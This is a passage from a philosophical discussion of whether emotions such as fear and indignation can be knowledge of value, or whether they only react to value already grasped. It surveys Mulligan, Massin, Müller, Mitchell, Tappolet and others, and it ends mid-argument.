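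The last row of the table, Mulligan's example, is the only one that would guarantee a value. But the guarantee may come from the words "the injustice" and not from "felt". "Maria missed the injustice of the sharing" also implies that the sharing was unjust, and missing an injustice is not a way of knowing about it. So Mulligan's example is not enough to show that there is a feeling people can have only when something really is unjust.

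### Experiences that can mislead

Massin points out that perceptual theorists usually concede from the start that emotions are not factive in the way perception is. If Paul hears a tiger growling, then the tiger is growling, and if it is not, he only seems to hear it. But Paul can really be afraid of a tiger that poses no danger. If fear were a perception of danger in this strict sense, he would only seem to be afraid. Theorists such as Tappolet therefore call emotions perceptual *experiences*, which can be accurate or illusory. On this view, Paul's fear of a harmless tiger is real but misleads him about the danger.

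This explains how emotions can be mistaken, but it means that fear does not guarantee that there is any danger. Poellner's *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion* describes the perceptual view as the claim that emotional experiences disclose values "in favourable circumstances". Anyone who holds this view has to say which circumstances are favourable, which is much the same problem as saying what "appropriately" must exclude. They also have to say whether Sam's fear in those circumstances *is* knowledge of the danger or only justifies him in judging that the dog is dangerous. His occasional fear of harmless dogs does not settle this.

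## Can a reaction be knowledge?

Even if Maria's indignation were never mistaken, Mulligan would still object to counting it as knowledge, because it is negative and because it is a reaction. He raises both objections against desire too. They need separate treatment because a state might be open to only one of them.

### Positive and negative states

Many emotions have opposites. Scorn, for example, is the opposite of respect. The negative counterpart of desire is aversion, the state of shrinking from something.

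The opposites of knowledge are ignorance and error, and neither is a negative kind of knowledge in the way that aversion is a negative kind of wanting. A man who does not know that his train has left may have no idea where it is, which is ignorance, or he may be sure that it is still at the platform, which is error. Knowing bad news is not a negative kind of knowledge either, because only the news is bad. Mulligan takes this difference as a reason to think that emotions and desires cannot be knowledge.

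Mulligan's own examples limit the objection a little. Surprise has no valence, and enjoyment is positive but has no opposite. The argument also has a gap. Mulligan says that knowledge lacks valence "in all its most familiar manifestations", such as knowing a friend or knowing what time it is. His opponents think that people have a less familiar kind of knowledge by feeling, and they can say that this kind has valence. Similarly, seeing a bus arrive is a way of coming to know that it has arrived, even though seeing can be sharp or blurred and knowing that seven is a prime number can't.

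The objection may also exclude Mulligan's own candidate for affective knowledge. He thinks that Maria first feels the injustice, in a way that is neither positive nor negative, and then becomes indignant. *Value Feelings* (2023) argues that people can feel a value before they have any emotion about it, but allows that such a feeling, like the feeling that someone has treated you with disrespect, may itself be unpleasant. If that feeling can be unpleasant and still be a grasp of the disrespect, then valence does not prevent a state from being knowledge.

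### Why Mulligan counts belief as a reaction

Mulligan uses "reaction" to mean an answer to what a person has already taken in or seems to have taken in. This is narrower than the loose sense in which every perception is a reaction because the eyes react to light. *Value Feelings* compares the two views of emotion using email. On one view an emotion is like an email that brings news, and on the other it is like the reply.

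Mulligan thinks that any state with a positive or negative character is a reaction. He counts belief as a reaction too, because it has a negative counterpart, disbelief, which he distinguishes from believing the opposite. He argues that if knowledge were belief with something added, it would also have to come in positive and negative kinds.

Ordinary speech gives him some support. "How do you know?" is a request for a source, and a good answer is "I saw it" or "She told me". "How do you believe it?" hardly makes sense, except as a question about manner, with an answer like "Passionately". "Why do you believe it?" is an ordinary question, but "Why do you know it?" is not. Mulligan admits that this last point is inconclusive, because the oddness may come from whatever turns a belief into knowledge. He is right to be cautious, because something similar happens with guesses. You can ask a quiz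 contestant for what reason she guessed Lima, but it would be strange to ask for what reason she guessed *correctly*, even though it is the same guess.

Denying that belief can be knowledge also creates a difficulty for Mulligan, who needs another account of how people come to know things. He proposes that they do so by recognising the same fact twice. Sam comes to know that Maria is sad when he sees that she is and identifies this fact with the one he sees a moment later, or with the one he had in mind when somebody asked him about her. Mulligan accepts that, on this account, learning something from a proof requires going through it at least twice, and learning something from another person requires a double take. But a passenger who hears a platform announcement once and walks to the right platform seems to know where the train is.

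He also has to say that people can come to know something without believing it. This is plausible in some cases. A man who reads that his brother has died may understand the letter and still be unable to believe it. But Mulligan thinks the lasting state of knowing requires belief. It seems to follow that the man has come to know that his brother is dead and yet does not know it, which is awkward to say.

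There may be independent reasons to separate knowledge from belief. Antilici's *Knowledge First* discusses an argument from child development that the concept of belief cannot come before the concept of knowledge. Even if that is right, some beliefs could still be knowledge, just as dogs are animals even if a child learns the word "dog" before "animal".

So Mulligan's objection should not trouble anyone who accepts the traditional account of knowledge. On that account, some beliefs are knowledge, and according to Mulligan, beliefs are reactions, so some reactions are knowledge. Similarly, if Gregory is right that Maria's desire to step in is a belief that she has a reason to, then calling it a reaction gives no special ground for denying that it is knowledge.

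### For what reason?

A newer version of the objection relies on reasons instead of opposites. Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, points out that "Why is Sam angry about Sally's remark?" can ask for three things:

- It can ask for a cause, and the answer may be that he has drunk too much.
- It can ask for Sam's *motivating reason*, the consideration in the light of which he is angry. Sam is not angry in the light of having drunk too much, but he may be angry in the light of something Sally said about his work.
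- It can ask for a justification, and if Sally was trying to provoke him, he may have one.

Brady pointed out that it makes little sense to ask for Sam's reasons for seeing a tree, though we can ask what caused him to see it. Müller thinks the same is true of grasping, detecting, discovering and becoming aware of something. His objection therefore applies to anyone who thinks that emotions make people aware of value, not only to those who compare emotions with sight. Deonna and Teroni had argued against the perceptual theory on the grounds that people have reasons for emotions but not for perceptions, and Müller uses the same difference against their own attitudinal theory.

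*Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value*, a later paper by Müller, makes the point with the word "respond". A newspaper could write that a jury responded to a man's crimes with severe punishment and indignation. Both count as responses because the jury punished him and felt indignant in the light of his crimes. People also respond to an attack with fear. But nobody would write that Tom responded to the attack with awareness, or that a tourist responded to the sunset with perception.

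Müller still thinks that emotions matter, as ways of *acknowledging* a value that a person is already aware of. A widow may sincerely judge that her husband is gone forever and feel nothing. She seems to have left something undone, and Müller would say that she has not fully acknowledged her loss. This suggests another way to understand Jean Valjean, who knew that robbing the boy was wrong before he lay awake weeping. His guilt might have been a way of acknowledging that wrong, without giving him any new knowledge.

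People also have reasons for many of their desires. Someone may want to go to China for the food. This is a difficulty for Oddie, who thinks that wanting something is a way of its seeming good, because people don't have motivating reasons for how things seem to them, such as the Müller-Lyer lines looking unequal. Cravings are less of a problem for him, because a person may suddenly crave something sweet for no reason, and in that respect a craving is more like an appearance.

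### Massin's argument

Massin uses reasons to argue for the *reactive theory*, on which emotions respond to a value that a person has already grasped or seems to have grasped. Suppose that Mary fears a tiger. On this theory the tiger appears dangerous to her, and she fears it for that reason. Massin's argument runs as follows:

1. People have reasons for their emotions.
2. If the perceptual theory is true, these reasons do not include the value of the thing the emotion is about.
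3. If the attitudinal theory is true, they do not include it either.
4. If the reactive theory is true, they do include it.
5. The reasons for emotions do include the value.
6. So the perceptual and attitudinal theories are false, and only the reactive theory may be true.

The claim about the perceptual theory assumes that nothing explains itself. If fearing the tiger just is experiencing it as dangerous, Mary cannot fear it *because* she experiences it as dangerous. Tappolet accepts this, and says a dog's sharp teeth and short temper are the reason to fear it. Deonna and Teroni say something similar. If they said Mary's reason was the apparent danger, she would have to be aware of it before she was afraid, and their theory would become the reactive theory.

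Not everyone accepts that people have reasons for emotions. Barry Maguire argued in 2018 that reasons compete, as when the price of a holiday counts against going and the weather counts in favour. Considerations about emotions don't seem to compete. The cruelty of a joke supports indignation and its wit supports amusement, but the cruelty doesn't make the joke less witty. Massin agrees there is a difference but thinks it lies in the emotions. He imagines bodies that a force can move only by pushing at one spot, in one direction and with one strength. Several forces could never combine to move such a body, but whatever did move it would still be a force. Similarly, each emotion may respond to only one kind of reason.

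Massin gives two arguments for the claim that reasons for emotions include the value. First, people rarely know all the facts that make something dangerous. A lion with sharp teeth is not dangerous if it is behind bars, or tame, or about to die of a heart attack. Massin concludes that if Mary's reason for fearing a lion had to consist of facts like these, her fear would almost never be justified. But a reason can be good without including all the relevant facts. Dark clouds are a good reason to take an umbrella, although they do not guarantee rain and few people could list everything else that rain depends on.

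The argument is more convincing for beauty. A listener who enjoys Rameau may say that she enjoys the grace of his music but be unable to name any arrangement of notes that accounts for it. In that case the value seems to be her only reason for enjoying the music.

Second, Massin points to explanations of fear that sound wrong. Someone might say that a lion frightens her because of its sharp teeth and speed, but that these don't make it at all dangerous. This is hard to understand. Massin thinks the teeth seemed to explain the fear only because the listener assumed they made the lion dangerous. It is much easier to understand someone who says the lion frightens her because it is dangerous, but not because of its teeth.

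If all this is right, Mary was aware of the danger, or seemed to be, before she was afraid, so her fear did not reveal it to her. Her fear might still be *knowledge* of the danger, because people can come to know the same thing in more than one way. Someone who sees that a stove is lit can also feel its heat. To rule out something similar for fear, Massin needs his additional claim that people never have reasons for knowing, only for states such as beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions. Since belief is on that list, anyone who thinks that some beliefs are knowledge will find this claim as doubtful as Mulligan's. It may show only that "For what reason do you know?" is a strange question, like the question about the correct guess.

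### A response that reveals something

Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-emotional value awareness and the content-priority view*, accepts that an emotion may be a response but denies that it has to be a response to value. He describes fear as "a self-standing affective evaluation". For example, Mary sees a large animal running towards her and responds with fear, and the animal first appears dangerous to her through this response. In *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, he calls the idea that emotions react to earlier evaluations a misunderstanding of how evaluation forms part of emotional experience.

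Amusement is perhaps the easiest case to see this way. When someone hears a good punchline, his amusement seems to be how its funniness strikes him. He has to hear the words first, but he doesn't usually seem to notice how funny they are and then become amused. Massin would point out that on a gloomy day a person can see that something is funny without being amused. That may show that there is another way to recognise what is funny, but not that people use it every time they laugh.

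Mitchell's reply also weakens the argument from the word "respond". Tom cannot respond to the attack with awareness of the attack, because he must already be aware of it to respond to it at all. This does not prevent him from responding with awareness of something else. We can say "She responded to the diagnosis with a sudden sense of how little time she had", and that sense could well be knowledge. Similarly, Tom might respond to the attack with a sense of its danger, and that sense might be his fear.

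This shows that a response *can* reveal a value, but not that fear does. Whether fear does depends partly on whether Tom has to find the attack dangerous before it can give him a reason to be afraid.

### Do people mention danger?

In *Reasons for Fear*, Díaz and Tappolet argue that he does not. They grant that fear has motivating reasons, but think "a tiger is about to attack me" can be such a reason by itself. Mary could then learn of the danger by being afraid, even though she is afraid for a reason.

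Müller and Mulligan had both suggested that people commonly explain emotions by mentioning the value. To test this, Díaz and Tappolet searched a corpus of American English that contains more than a billion words from conversation, fiction, newspapers, films and websites. They found 175 uses of "afraid because", 3 of which were followed within a few words by "danger", "threat", "risk", "harm" or a related word. Of the 630 uses of "afraid of ... because", 12 were followed by one of these words. Both rates are below 2%, and the matches include some irrelevant sentences, such as one of the 12 about how it is irrational to be afraid of tarantulas because they aren't dangerous.

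Díaz and Tappolet quote some of the other explanations as examples of reasons that do not mention a value. One speaker was afraid of a man "because he was roaring at me". Another said that people had been afraid of the speaker's group because its members always wore uniforms and marched in large numbers.

These counts are good evidence that people don't *usually* explain fear by mentioning danger, but much weaker evidence about what people's reasons are, because speakers leave out what their listeners can infer. A man who says he ran because the bus was leaving does not add that he wanted to catch it. Similarly, a listener learns very little from "I was afraid of him because he was dangerous" and much more from "because he was roaring at me". So even if everyone who is afraid has first noticed some danger, we should expect them to mention details like the roaring rather than the danger itself.

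The search also depends on a short list of words. Another explanation that Díaz and Tappolet quote as not mentioning a value is that people were afraid of fire because "it can kill you". This is a fact about fire, but it also clearly describes a danger.

Díaz and Tappolet anticipated the reply that such explanations presuppose danger, and ran a survey to test it. They showed each of 51 people two of three statements saying that some fact gives reasons to be afraid of something, and asked whether they agreed and why. Díaz and Tappolet expected that people who accepted a fact as a reason only because they assumed it made something dangerous would say so.

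| Fact said to give reasons for fear | Participants who agreed | Of these, mentioned danger, threat, risk or harm |
|---|---|---|
| An animal has big sharp teeth and is approaching rapidly | 31 of 33 | 8 of 31 |
| Unhygienic street food can cause food poisoning | 28 of 37 | 5 of 28 |
| A cliff edge is high and slippery | 28 of 32 | 12 of 28 |
| **All three** | **87 of 102** | **25 of 87** |

The remaining answers mostly used words such as "attack", "sick" and "fall". Díaz and Tappolet argue that if these words also count as presupposing a negative evaluation, no evidence about language could count against the reactive theory. They also conclude from the 25 answers that danger is neither too obvious to mention nor too hard to put into words.

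Their complaint about evidence is fair, but if unspoken assumptions are what matter, counting words can neither support nor refute the reactive theory. The 25 answers do not settle the matter, because a few people may mention something that most leave out as obvious. Also, the survey question was whether a fact *gives* people reasons to be afraid, while the dispute is about the reasons for which frightened people are in fact afraid. Díaz and Tappolet acknowledge this difference, but reply that reactive theorists themselves closely connect the two kinds of reason.

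They have a better argument about Massin's strange sentence. A person who says that the lion's teeth do not make it at all dangerous considers the teeth harmless, and it is hard to understand why anyone would fear something for a feature she considers harmless. But considering something harmless is different from not yet having considered whether it is dangerous. It would be equally strange to say, "I walked across the floor, which I thought would collapse under me," yet people cross floors every day without first thinking about whether the floor will hold.

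A fairer test would use a speaker who doesn't know whether the thing she fears is dangerous. "I don't know whether that dog is dangerous, but its teeth frighten me" sounds normal. This favours Díaz and Tappolet, though not decisively. A reactive theorist can say that the dog *appears* dangerous to the speaker before she has made up her mind, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who has no opinion about its shape.

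In *Replies*, Tappolet (2024) holds that a person must see or hear a tiger, or at least believe that one is nearby, to fear it and so become aware of its danger. She does not think the person must be aware of the danger first. On her view, fear by default justifies the belief that the tiger is dangerous, unless the person has reason to think that the fear rests on a bad reason. She also describes Milona's alternative, on which seeing the tiger justifies the fear, and the justified fear then justifies the belief. On either view, fear could have reasons and people could still learn something new from it. But both are accounts of what justifies a belief, and neither includes the claim that the fear itself is knowledge.

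### Pleasure as knowledge of beauty

Gorodeisky and Marcus make the bolder claim in *Aesthetic Knowledge* that the pleasure a person takes in a beautiful thing can *be* her knowledge that it is beautiful. Someone who reads a favourable review of the film *The Souvenir* may come to know that it is excellent, but only through a belief based on the critic's word. A person who watches the film and enjoys it for what makes it good knows that it is excellent by enjoying it. Gorodeisky and Marcus think that the reader's kind of knowledge ultimately depends on the viewer's.

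They agree with Müller and Massin that people have reasons for feelings but not for perceptions, and that feelings are responses and are positive or negative. But they deny that any of this prevents a feeling from being direct knowledge. They compare feelings to intentional actions. If you are intentionally walking to the zoo, you know where you are going by doing so, and you don't need to smell the animals to find out. You also have a reason for walking there, so at least one kind of direct knowledge seems compatible with having reasons.

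They answer the objection about valence by saying that people grasp beauty through pleasure. A person doesn't infer that a film is good from noticing that she is pleased, just as she doesn't infer that there is a table in front of her from examining her visual sensations. Pleasure in their sense may be a feeling that the film deserves her attention and a desire to keep watching, even when the film is painful to watch. If pleasure presents things as good and displeasure presents them as bad, affective knowledge can be positive or negative because value can be.

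One might object that a person can grasp beauty with displeasure. A jealous composer who hears a rival's new quartet may be miserable because he hears how beautiful it is. Mulligan could say that the composer first feels the beauty and then reacts to it with misery. Gorodeisky and Marcus could reply that the composer also enjoys the quartet, and that this unwelcome enjoyment makes him miserable. Their reply seems at least as natural as Mulligan's, but it would be harder to give if the composer sincerely said he felt no pleasure.

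Gorodeisky and Marcus do not think that every feeling is knowledge. A man may grieve when his football team loses, but his grief is not knowledge that the loss deserves grief, because it doesn't. His grief over a friend's death can be knowledge, but only if he grieves *because* the death deserves it. They illustrate this sense of "because" with Kaito, who is angry at his mother. He may be angry because he slept for only two hours, or because she burned his toast. Only the burned toast can be his reason, and only if he is aware that she burned it and takes this to warrant his anger. Even then, he does not know that his anger is deserved, since burned toast is a poor reason for anger. Maria's hunger is like Kaito's lack of sleep. When it makes her indignant at everyone she meets, her indignation is not knowledge of the injustice, because the injustice is not why she feels it.

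Their condition seems to bring back Massin's problem. If a man grieves because his friend's death deserves grief, it may seem that he must first know that it does, in which case his grief cannot be how he knows it. Gorodeisky and Marcus themselves say that nothing rationally explains itself.

Their account of inference suggests an answer. A detective who concludes that the butler is innocent because he has an alibi must take the alibi to support the butler's innocence. Taking it this way is part of how the detective treats his evidence, rather than a further piece of evidence. Likewise, the man's reason for grieving may be that his friend is dead, and in grieving he takes this as something that deserves grief. The value would then be part of how he takes his reason, and he would not need to know about it beforehand. This also explains why Massin's sentence about the lion sounds wrong, since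 the speaker gives a reason for her fear and then denies that it supports being afraid.

The answer is incomplete. It explains how a person can take a death to deserve grief *in* grieving, but the football fan takes his team's loss to deserve grief in the same way, and he is wrong. Gorodeisky and Marcus still have to explain why the mourner's grief responds to a real value and the fan's does not. They do discuss mistakes about the facts, as when someone grieves over a death that never happened. They give no detailed account of these cases, but expect the right account of hallucination to cover them too. That account would not explain the fan's mistake, because his team really did lose.

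Someone who thinks Maria's indignation can be knowledge can still accept some of what Mulligan, Müller and Massin say. Each view requires rejecting something that others in the dispute find plausible.

| View | What it has to reject |
|---|---|
| Mulligan: no reaction is knowledge | Some beliefs are knowledge |
| Massin and Müller: emotions respond to apparent value | Emotions can be how people first become aware of value |
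| Mitchell: an emotion is a response that presents value | Becoming aware of a value cannot be a response |
| Díaz and Tappolet: fear can have reasons and still reveal danger | The reasons for fear must include danger |
| Gorodeisky and Marcus: a feeling can be knowledge of value | Knowledge has no valence, and people have no reasons for direct knowledge |

The idea that emotions reveal value is in a fairly strong position here, because the evidence from language does not show that fear must have danger as its reason, and a response can be a way of becoming aware of something. If Maria cannot be indignant until the sharing appears unjust to her, Massin and Müller must also explain what, other than an emotion, makes it appear so. Massin admits that the main difficulty for his theory is to show that people can grasp a value without an emotion.

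## If emotions are reactions, what grasps the value first?

Suppose Maria is indignant because the sharing already strikes her as unjust. Something other than her indignation must then have made her aware of the injustice. Mulligan thinks this was also a feeling, but not an emotion. He calls it being struck by a value, or feeling a value, and other philosophers call it *value-feeling*.

### What a value-feeling would have to be

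A value-feeling has to be a form of knowledge, so it must be factive. It acquaints Maria with the injustice without yet giving her the knowledge *that* the sharing is unjust. Similarly, someone can see the redness of a dress without noting that the dress is red.

Mulligan argues that whatever grasps value first must also be affective. One of his reasons is that people who are very sensitive to one value often become insensitive to others, which Nicolai Hartmann called the tyranny of values. People preoccupied with how healthy their food is, for example, may stop noticing how well it is cooked. If we grasped values through the intellect or something like eyesight, Mulligan argues, we could take in any number of them, as we do with colours. If we grasp them by feeling, one value can crowd out another because our capacity to feel is limited. But attention is limited too. A driver looking for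 a street sign may fail to see a cyclist, and this doesn't show that seeing is affective.

Finally, a value-feeling can't have valence or be a reaction. Mulligan imagines a man who is struck by a woman's brutality towards someone. He comes to dislike her, but a different sort of man might have admired her and sought her company. Both men would grasp the same brutality, and on Mulligan's account only their reactions are for or against it. So a value-feeling isn't an emotion in the usual sense. It isn't a desire either, because its object is a feature of the woman's behaviour, not something the man wants to be the case.

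Mulligan defends the possibility of a feeling that is neither for nor against anything by pointing to surprise, which still leads people to investigate things. The example shows that an affective state can move people without having valence, but not that such a state can acquaint anyone with a value, since people are surprised by whatever they did not expect, good or bad.

Mulligan also leaves open whether people can feel the value of something that has not happened yet. Maria might want to step in because she foresees that some of the children will go to bed hungry. If she cannot feel in advance how bad that would be, something else has to explain how she knows it.

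### Exclamations and people who are not moved

Mulligan's evidence that value-feelings exist comes partly from exclamations. Someone who says "How sad I am!" expresses sadness. Someone who says "How unjust!" doesn't mention an emotion, and Mulligan thinks such exclamations normally express none, except sometimes surprise. They don't express a desire either. He concludes that they express being struck by a value. People can exclaim insincerely, so the words alone don't prove that the speaker feels a value. But Mulligan thinks that if people sometimes mean what they exclaim, they sometimes feel values.

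Mitchell points out that "How terrifying it was!" has the same form as "How unjust!" and can obviously express fear, so we can't tell from an exclamation's form whether the feeling behind it is an emotion. "How unjust!" might also be a shortened judgement, with no particular feeling behind it.

The other evidence comes from people who notice a value and remain unmoved, as Maria seems to when she has indignation fatigue. Mitchell discusses a similar case of Mulligan's, in which a joke strikes someone as funny but produces no emotion. Mitchell argues that the person is mildly amused. Mild amusement is easy to overlook because it doesn't require laughter and hardly changes the body. Maria might likewise be very slightly indignant.

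This explanation is plausible for many jokes, but it is hard to test, because a critic can suggest a very faint emotion in any case that Mulligan describes. It also seems wrong for an editor who has read the same joke forty times and still marks it the best line in the script. But she may only be *judging* that it is funny, so her case doesn't clearly support value-feeling either.

Mitchell also imagines telling a friend that the *Mona Lisa* struck him as very beautiful but did not move him. He takes the friend's confusion as a sign that being struck by beauty and being moved by it are much the same. But a tourist who reaches the painting after five hours in the museum could say this too, and most people would know what she meant.

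### From Scheler to Hildebrand

The idea of value-feeling comes from the early phenomenologists, philosophers of the early twentieth century who tried to describe experience as people live it. De Monticelli, in *Is the Perceptual Model of Emotions Still a Good Competitor?*, credits Husserl, Scheler, Stein, Geiger, Hildebrand and Hartmann with the claim that feeling is essentially a perception of the value-qualities of things. This claim doesn't settle whether the feeling is an emotion.

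Reinach distinguished conditions of the self, such as being sad, from acts of feeling something in an object, and he criticized Hutcheson for confusing the two. Mulligan finds traces of this distinction in eighteenth-century English. People spoke of *delicacy of feeling*, meaning a sensitivity to things like rudeness and elegance, but there is no such thing as delicacy of emotion.

Philosophers disagree about whether Scheler thought the feeling by which people grasp value has valence. Mulligan reads him as saying that it doesn't. Peter Poellner, as Mitchell reports, thinks Scheler meant a felt approval or disapproval, which is a person's first contact with the value and not a reaction to an earlier contact. On this reading, part of what makes something good is that it calls for its own existence, and nobody can experience that call neutrally.

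Dietrich von Hildebrand gave the fullest account of value-feeling in two papers, from 1916 and 1922. In his later books he divided its role between two states. One is a *perception* of value, which gives knowledge but is not affective. The other is *being affected* by a value, as when something touches or stirs a person, which prepares the way for emotions. Hildebrand was careful not to call being affected a form of knowledge. Mulligan thinks there is a very good reason not to, which is that being moved has valence, so being moved by an injustice is not like being moved by a graceful gesture.

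Mulligan calls this a cautionary tale, because Hildebrand, the most convincing advocate of value-feeling, seems to have given it up. It also suggests that Mulligan's own requirements may be hard to meet together, since the state Hildebrand described had valence when it was clearly affective and was no longer affective when it was clearly knowledge.

Value-feeling still has defenders. *Feeling as Consciousness of Value* lists Drummond and Engelsen, who follow Husserl, and De Monticelli, Mulligan and Steinbock, who follow Scheler. In *Are Emotions Valueceptions or Responses to Values?*, Delamare (2023) calls defenders of value-feeling "Hildebrandians" and those who think emotions themselves apprehend value "Meinongians". Delamare finds a third position in Husserl, who accepted that some value-feelings are not emotions but held that the original experience of a value is always emotional. On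 a view like this, the tired Maria could feel the injustice without indignation, but her feeling would be secondary to a fuller experience that includes emotion.

### An emotion under another name?

Mitchell's objections to value-feeling amount to a dilemma. If Maria's value-feeling is enough like an emotion for us to recognise it as a feeling, it may just be mild indignation. If it isn't like an emotion, it is hard to say what it is, and philosophers seem to have introduced it only because their theory needed something to come before emotions. We use emotions, perceptions and judgements to explain all sorts of behaviour, but value-feelings don't seem to explain anything outside this debate.

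Müller (2021), in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, replies to the second half of the dilemma. Most people can use a word correctly without being able to state the rules for its use. To explain this, philosophers have suggested that speakers have an implicit grasp of the rules, unlike ordinary knowledge of facts. Müller thinks we can accept an awareness of value before emotion on similar grounds, without first having a full account of it. This is reasonable, but only if emotions do require an earlier awareness of value. Even then, that awareness might be something more familiar than value-feeling.

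### Judging first

The most familiar candidate is a judgement. Perhaps Sam first judges that the dog is dangerous and then becomes afraid. Mitchell gives three objections to this as a general account:

- Animals and infants have emotions, but they probably lack the concepts that such judgements require.
- A woman who has spent her first eighteen years in a grey room could be overcome with awe at the Grand Canyon, even if she has never had the concept of something awesome.
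- A rat darts out in front of a woman walking by a canal, and she shudders with disgust, apparently too fast to have judged anything.

The third objection is the weakest, since people also make some judgements very quickly. The first two are good evidence that not every emotion begins with a judgement, though some do. Someone who learns from her contract that her landlord has cheated her may well judge this first and then get angry.

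If a judgement comes first, it is unclear what the emotion adds. Suppose Sam's fear is justified only because he has already justifiably judged that the dog is dangerous. His fear then can't give him an independent reason to make that same judgement. Deonna and Teroni compare such an emotion to a messenger who passes on news and the sender's evidence for it but adds no evidence of her own. They call this the problem of redundancy.

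Value-feeling leads to the same result. If Maria's value-feeling has already acquainted her with the injustice, her indignation does not reveal it to her. Mulligan can accept this, because he never thought indignation was knowledge. This result is a problem for people who think emotions justify judgements about value by being experiences of value.

Those people might reply that indignation *seems* to present an injustice. But *Are emotions perceptions of value?* argues that an emotion could feel as it does even if its evaluative side came from outside it. Maria's indignation might seem to present the injustice only because she had grasped it a moment earlier. So the way an emotion feels does not settle whether the emotion itself grasps the value or reacts to a value already grasped.

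An emotion can be useful even if it only reacts to a value the person has already grasped. Maria might notice an injustice for a second as she hurries past, then forget it if her indignation did not keep her mind on it. Her indignation would then help her know about the injustice without being knowledge of it.

### Impressions and concerns

Something can appear dangerous to a person who has not judged that it is. Deonna and Teroni consider two kinds of impression that could come before an emotion. The first is sensory, as in the view that people can see wrongness much as they see pine trees. But offensive things have little visible in common. A person may take offence when someone steps on her foot, reads her private emails or keeps her waiting for an hour.

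The second kind of impression resembles an intuition rather than a sensory experience, so there is no need to find a common look. Mitchell notes, however, that an unemotional impression of beauty may be only the intellectual verdict of a dispassionate art critic. On either version, the emotion again only relays the impression, which does all the justifying. One could try to avoid this by treating the emotion as a second experience of the same value, but Deonna and Teroni doubt that people experience the danger twice whenever they are justifiably afraid.

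Müller suggests that people *construe* things as agreeing or conflicting with their concerns, and that their emotions respond to things construed in this way. For example, a pilot who is about to land sees a truck on the runway as an obstacle because it conflicts with her concern to land safely. This account explains why two people can react so differently to the same event. A film director who has paid for a crash scene might be delighted to see the truck there.

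Mitchell thinks the account works only when the construal is too general to explain an emotion. Pilots look out for safety on every landing, usually without feeling fear. When the danger is specific enough to explain fear, as when a car swerves towards a pedestrian, there does not seem to be a calm perception of danger before the fright.

Müller replies that this may happen too fast for the pedestrian to notice. People also brake for an obstacle before they can say what they have seen. Afterwards, the pedestrian can imagine the scene again and ask whether he would have been terrified if the car had been slower, further away, or heading somewhere else. He may find that he was frightened because the car was moving too fast for him to be sure of getting out of the way. Müller concludes that the pedestrian apprehended the car as a threat before he was afraid. But this exercise shows only what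 the fear responded to, not whether the apprehension came before the fear. The pedestrian would get the same answers if he had become aware of the threat through the fear itself.

### Are the teeth enough?

Perhaps we don't have to grasp the value before we feel the emotion. Things have their values because of their other properties. For example, a dog may be dangerous because it has sharp teeth and behaves erratically. On what Deonna and Teroni call the *simple view*, Sam's fear is justified if he is aware of the teeth and behaviour that make the dog dangerous, even if he has no earlier judgement or impression of danger. To check that he is responding to danger and not merely to teeth, we can ask what else would have frightened him, as with Jane's anger.

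Müller objects that a woman who keeps the dog to guard her house may be pleased about the same teeth and aggressiveness. These features give Sam a reason to be afraid only because they make the dog dangerous, so Müller thinks Sam must already have apprehended the dog as a danger. He compares fear to thanking. We can't make sense of someone thanking a neighbour unless she thinks the neighbour has done something good for her.

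Müller is right that Sam and the owner take the teeth differently, but that difference could lie in Sam's fear and the owner's contentment rather than come before them. The comparison with thanking supports the claim that fear involves taking something to be dangerous, but it gives weaker support to the claim that we do so before we feel the fear. People can usually say what they are thankful for before they say thank you, whereas someone who jumps back from a dog often can't say what frightened him until afterwards.

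Emotions have the best chance of adding to what people know if the simple view is right. Sharp teeth, thin ice and a loaded gun have little in common apart from being dangerous. A person needs something to guide her in judging them all dangerous, and Deonna and Teroni suggest that this could be fear. Sam's awareness of the teeth would then justify his fear, but only the fear would justify his judgement that the dog is dangerous.

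They also see a problem with this suggestion. If awareness of the teeth is enough to justify the fear without any impression of danger, it may be enough to justify the judgement of danger too. The fear would then only pass on a justification that the awareness already provides.

The answer may depend on the person. A vet who has learned how dogs behave before they bite can judge that a particular dog is dangerous without fearing it. A small child has no such knowledge, and her fear may be the only thing that sets the dog apart for her from the other large animals she has met. The simple view therefore allows fear to be a person's first awareness of danger, even if experts can recognize danger without it.

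### Acknowledging a value

In *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value*, Müller argues that emotions have a practical role, which is to let people acknowledge values they already know about. This is meant to explain why people care so much about having the right emotions, which may seem strange if emotions only inform people about value.

He explains this with the example of Peter, who acknowledges his colleagues as colleagues. To do this, Peter must treat them as it is appropriate to treat colleagues. If he sees them only as rivals for promotion, he fails. He must also treat them this way *because* they are his colleagues. If he is considerate only to win their favour, he fails again. Peter already knows who his colleagues are, and he acts on this knowledge rather than gaining it by treating them well. In the same way, someone who admires protesters for their courage feels towards them as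 it is appropriate to feel towards courageous people, and does so because they are courageous.

People can also acknowledge a value that isn't there. An art critic might complain that admirers of kitsch concede an excellence it doesn't have. So an emotion can be mistaken and still be an acknowledgement.

Müller thinks acknowledging something gives it a certain standing. A thief is guilty from the moment he steals, but a court's verdict makes his guilt count in law and affirms the law he broke. Similarly, grief makes a loss count for the mourner, and Maria's indignation would affirm her concern for fairness.

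This explains well why the widow who feels nothing seems to have left something undone, but it doesn't show that emotions never reveal value. Peter learned who his colleagues were before he treated them as colleagues, but acknowledging something need not come after learning it. Someone who cries "It's you!" at a railway station may recognise an old friend and greet him at the same moment. Maria's indignation could likewise be both how she grasps the injustice and how she acknowledges it.

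Müller also holds that values give people reasons for emotion only because of what those people care about. This is plausible for a parent's pride, but less so for indignation at a father who beats his toddler. A reader who feels indifferent still seems to have a reason for indignation and to be failing to respond to it.

### Value as what merits a response

The views so far all treat value as something a person could grasp first and respond to afterwards. Alternatively, being valuable may just be meriting a certain response. On this view, called the fitting-attitude analysis of value, for a joke to be funny is just for it to merit amusement. One version of this analysis is the buck-passing account.

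Teroni, in *Emotions as Value Enablers*, explains why it is more natural to understand funniness as meriting amusement than to understand truth as meriting belief. The truth about exactly how many grains of sand are on a beach hardly merits anyone's belief, but a joke too bland to merit amusement isn't funny. Whether a joke is funny depends on whether it merits amusement, so a bad joke does not become funny because a drunk audience laughs at it.

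When someone asks why a joke is funny, we mention its timing, not anyone's amusement. Teroni uses a distinction from Jonathan Dancy to explain how amusement can still belong in an account of what the joke is like. If you promised to help a friend, the promise is your reason to help. The fact that nobody forced you to promise isn't a second reason, but without it the promise would not be a reason at all. Similarly, the timing and incongruity make the joke funny, and amusement allows them to do so.

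Mulligan has two objections to analysing value in this way. The first is that it leads to a regress:

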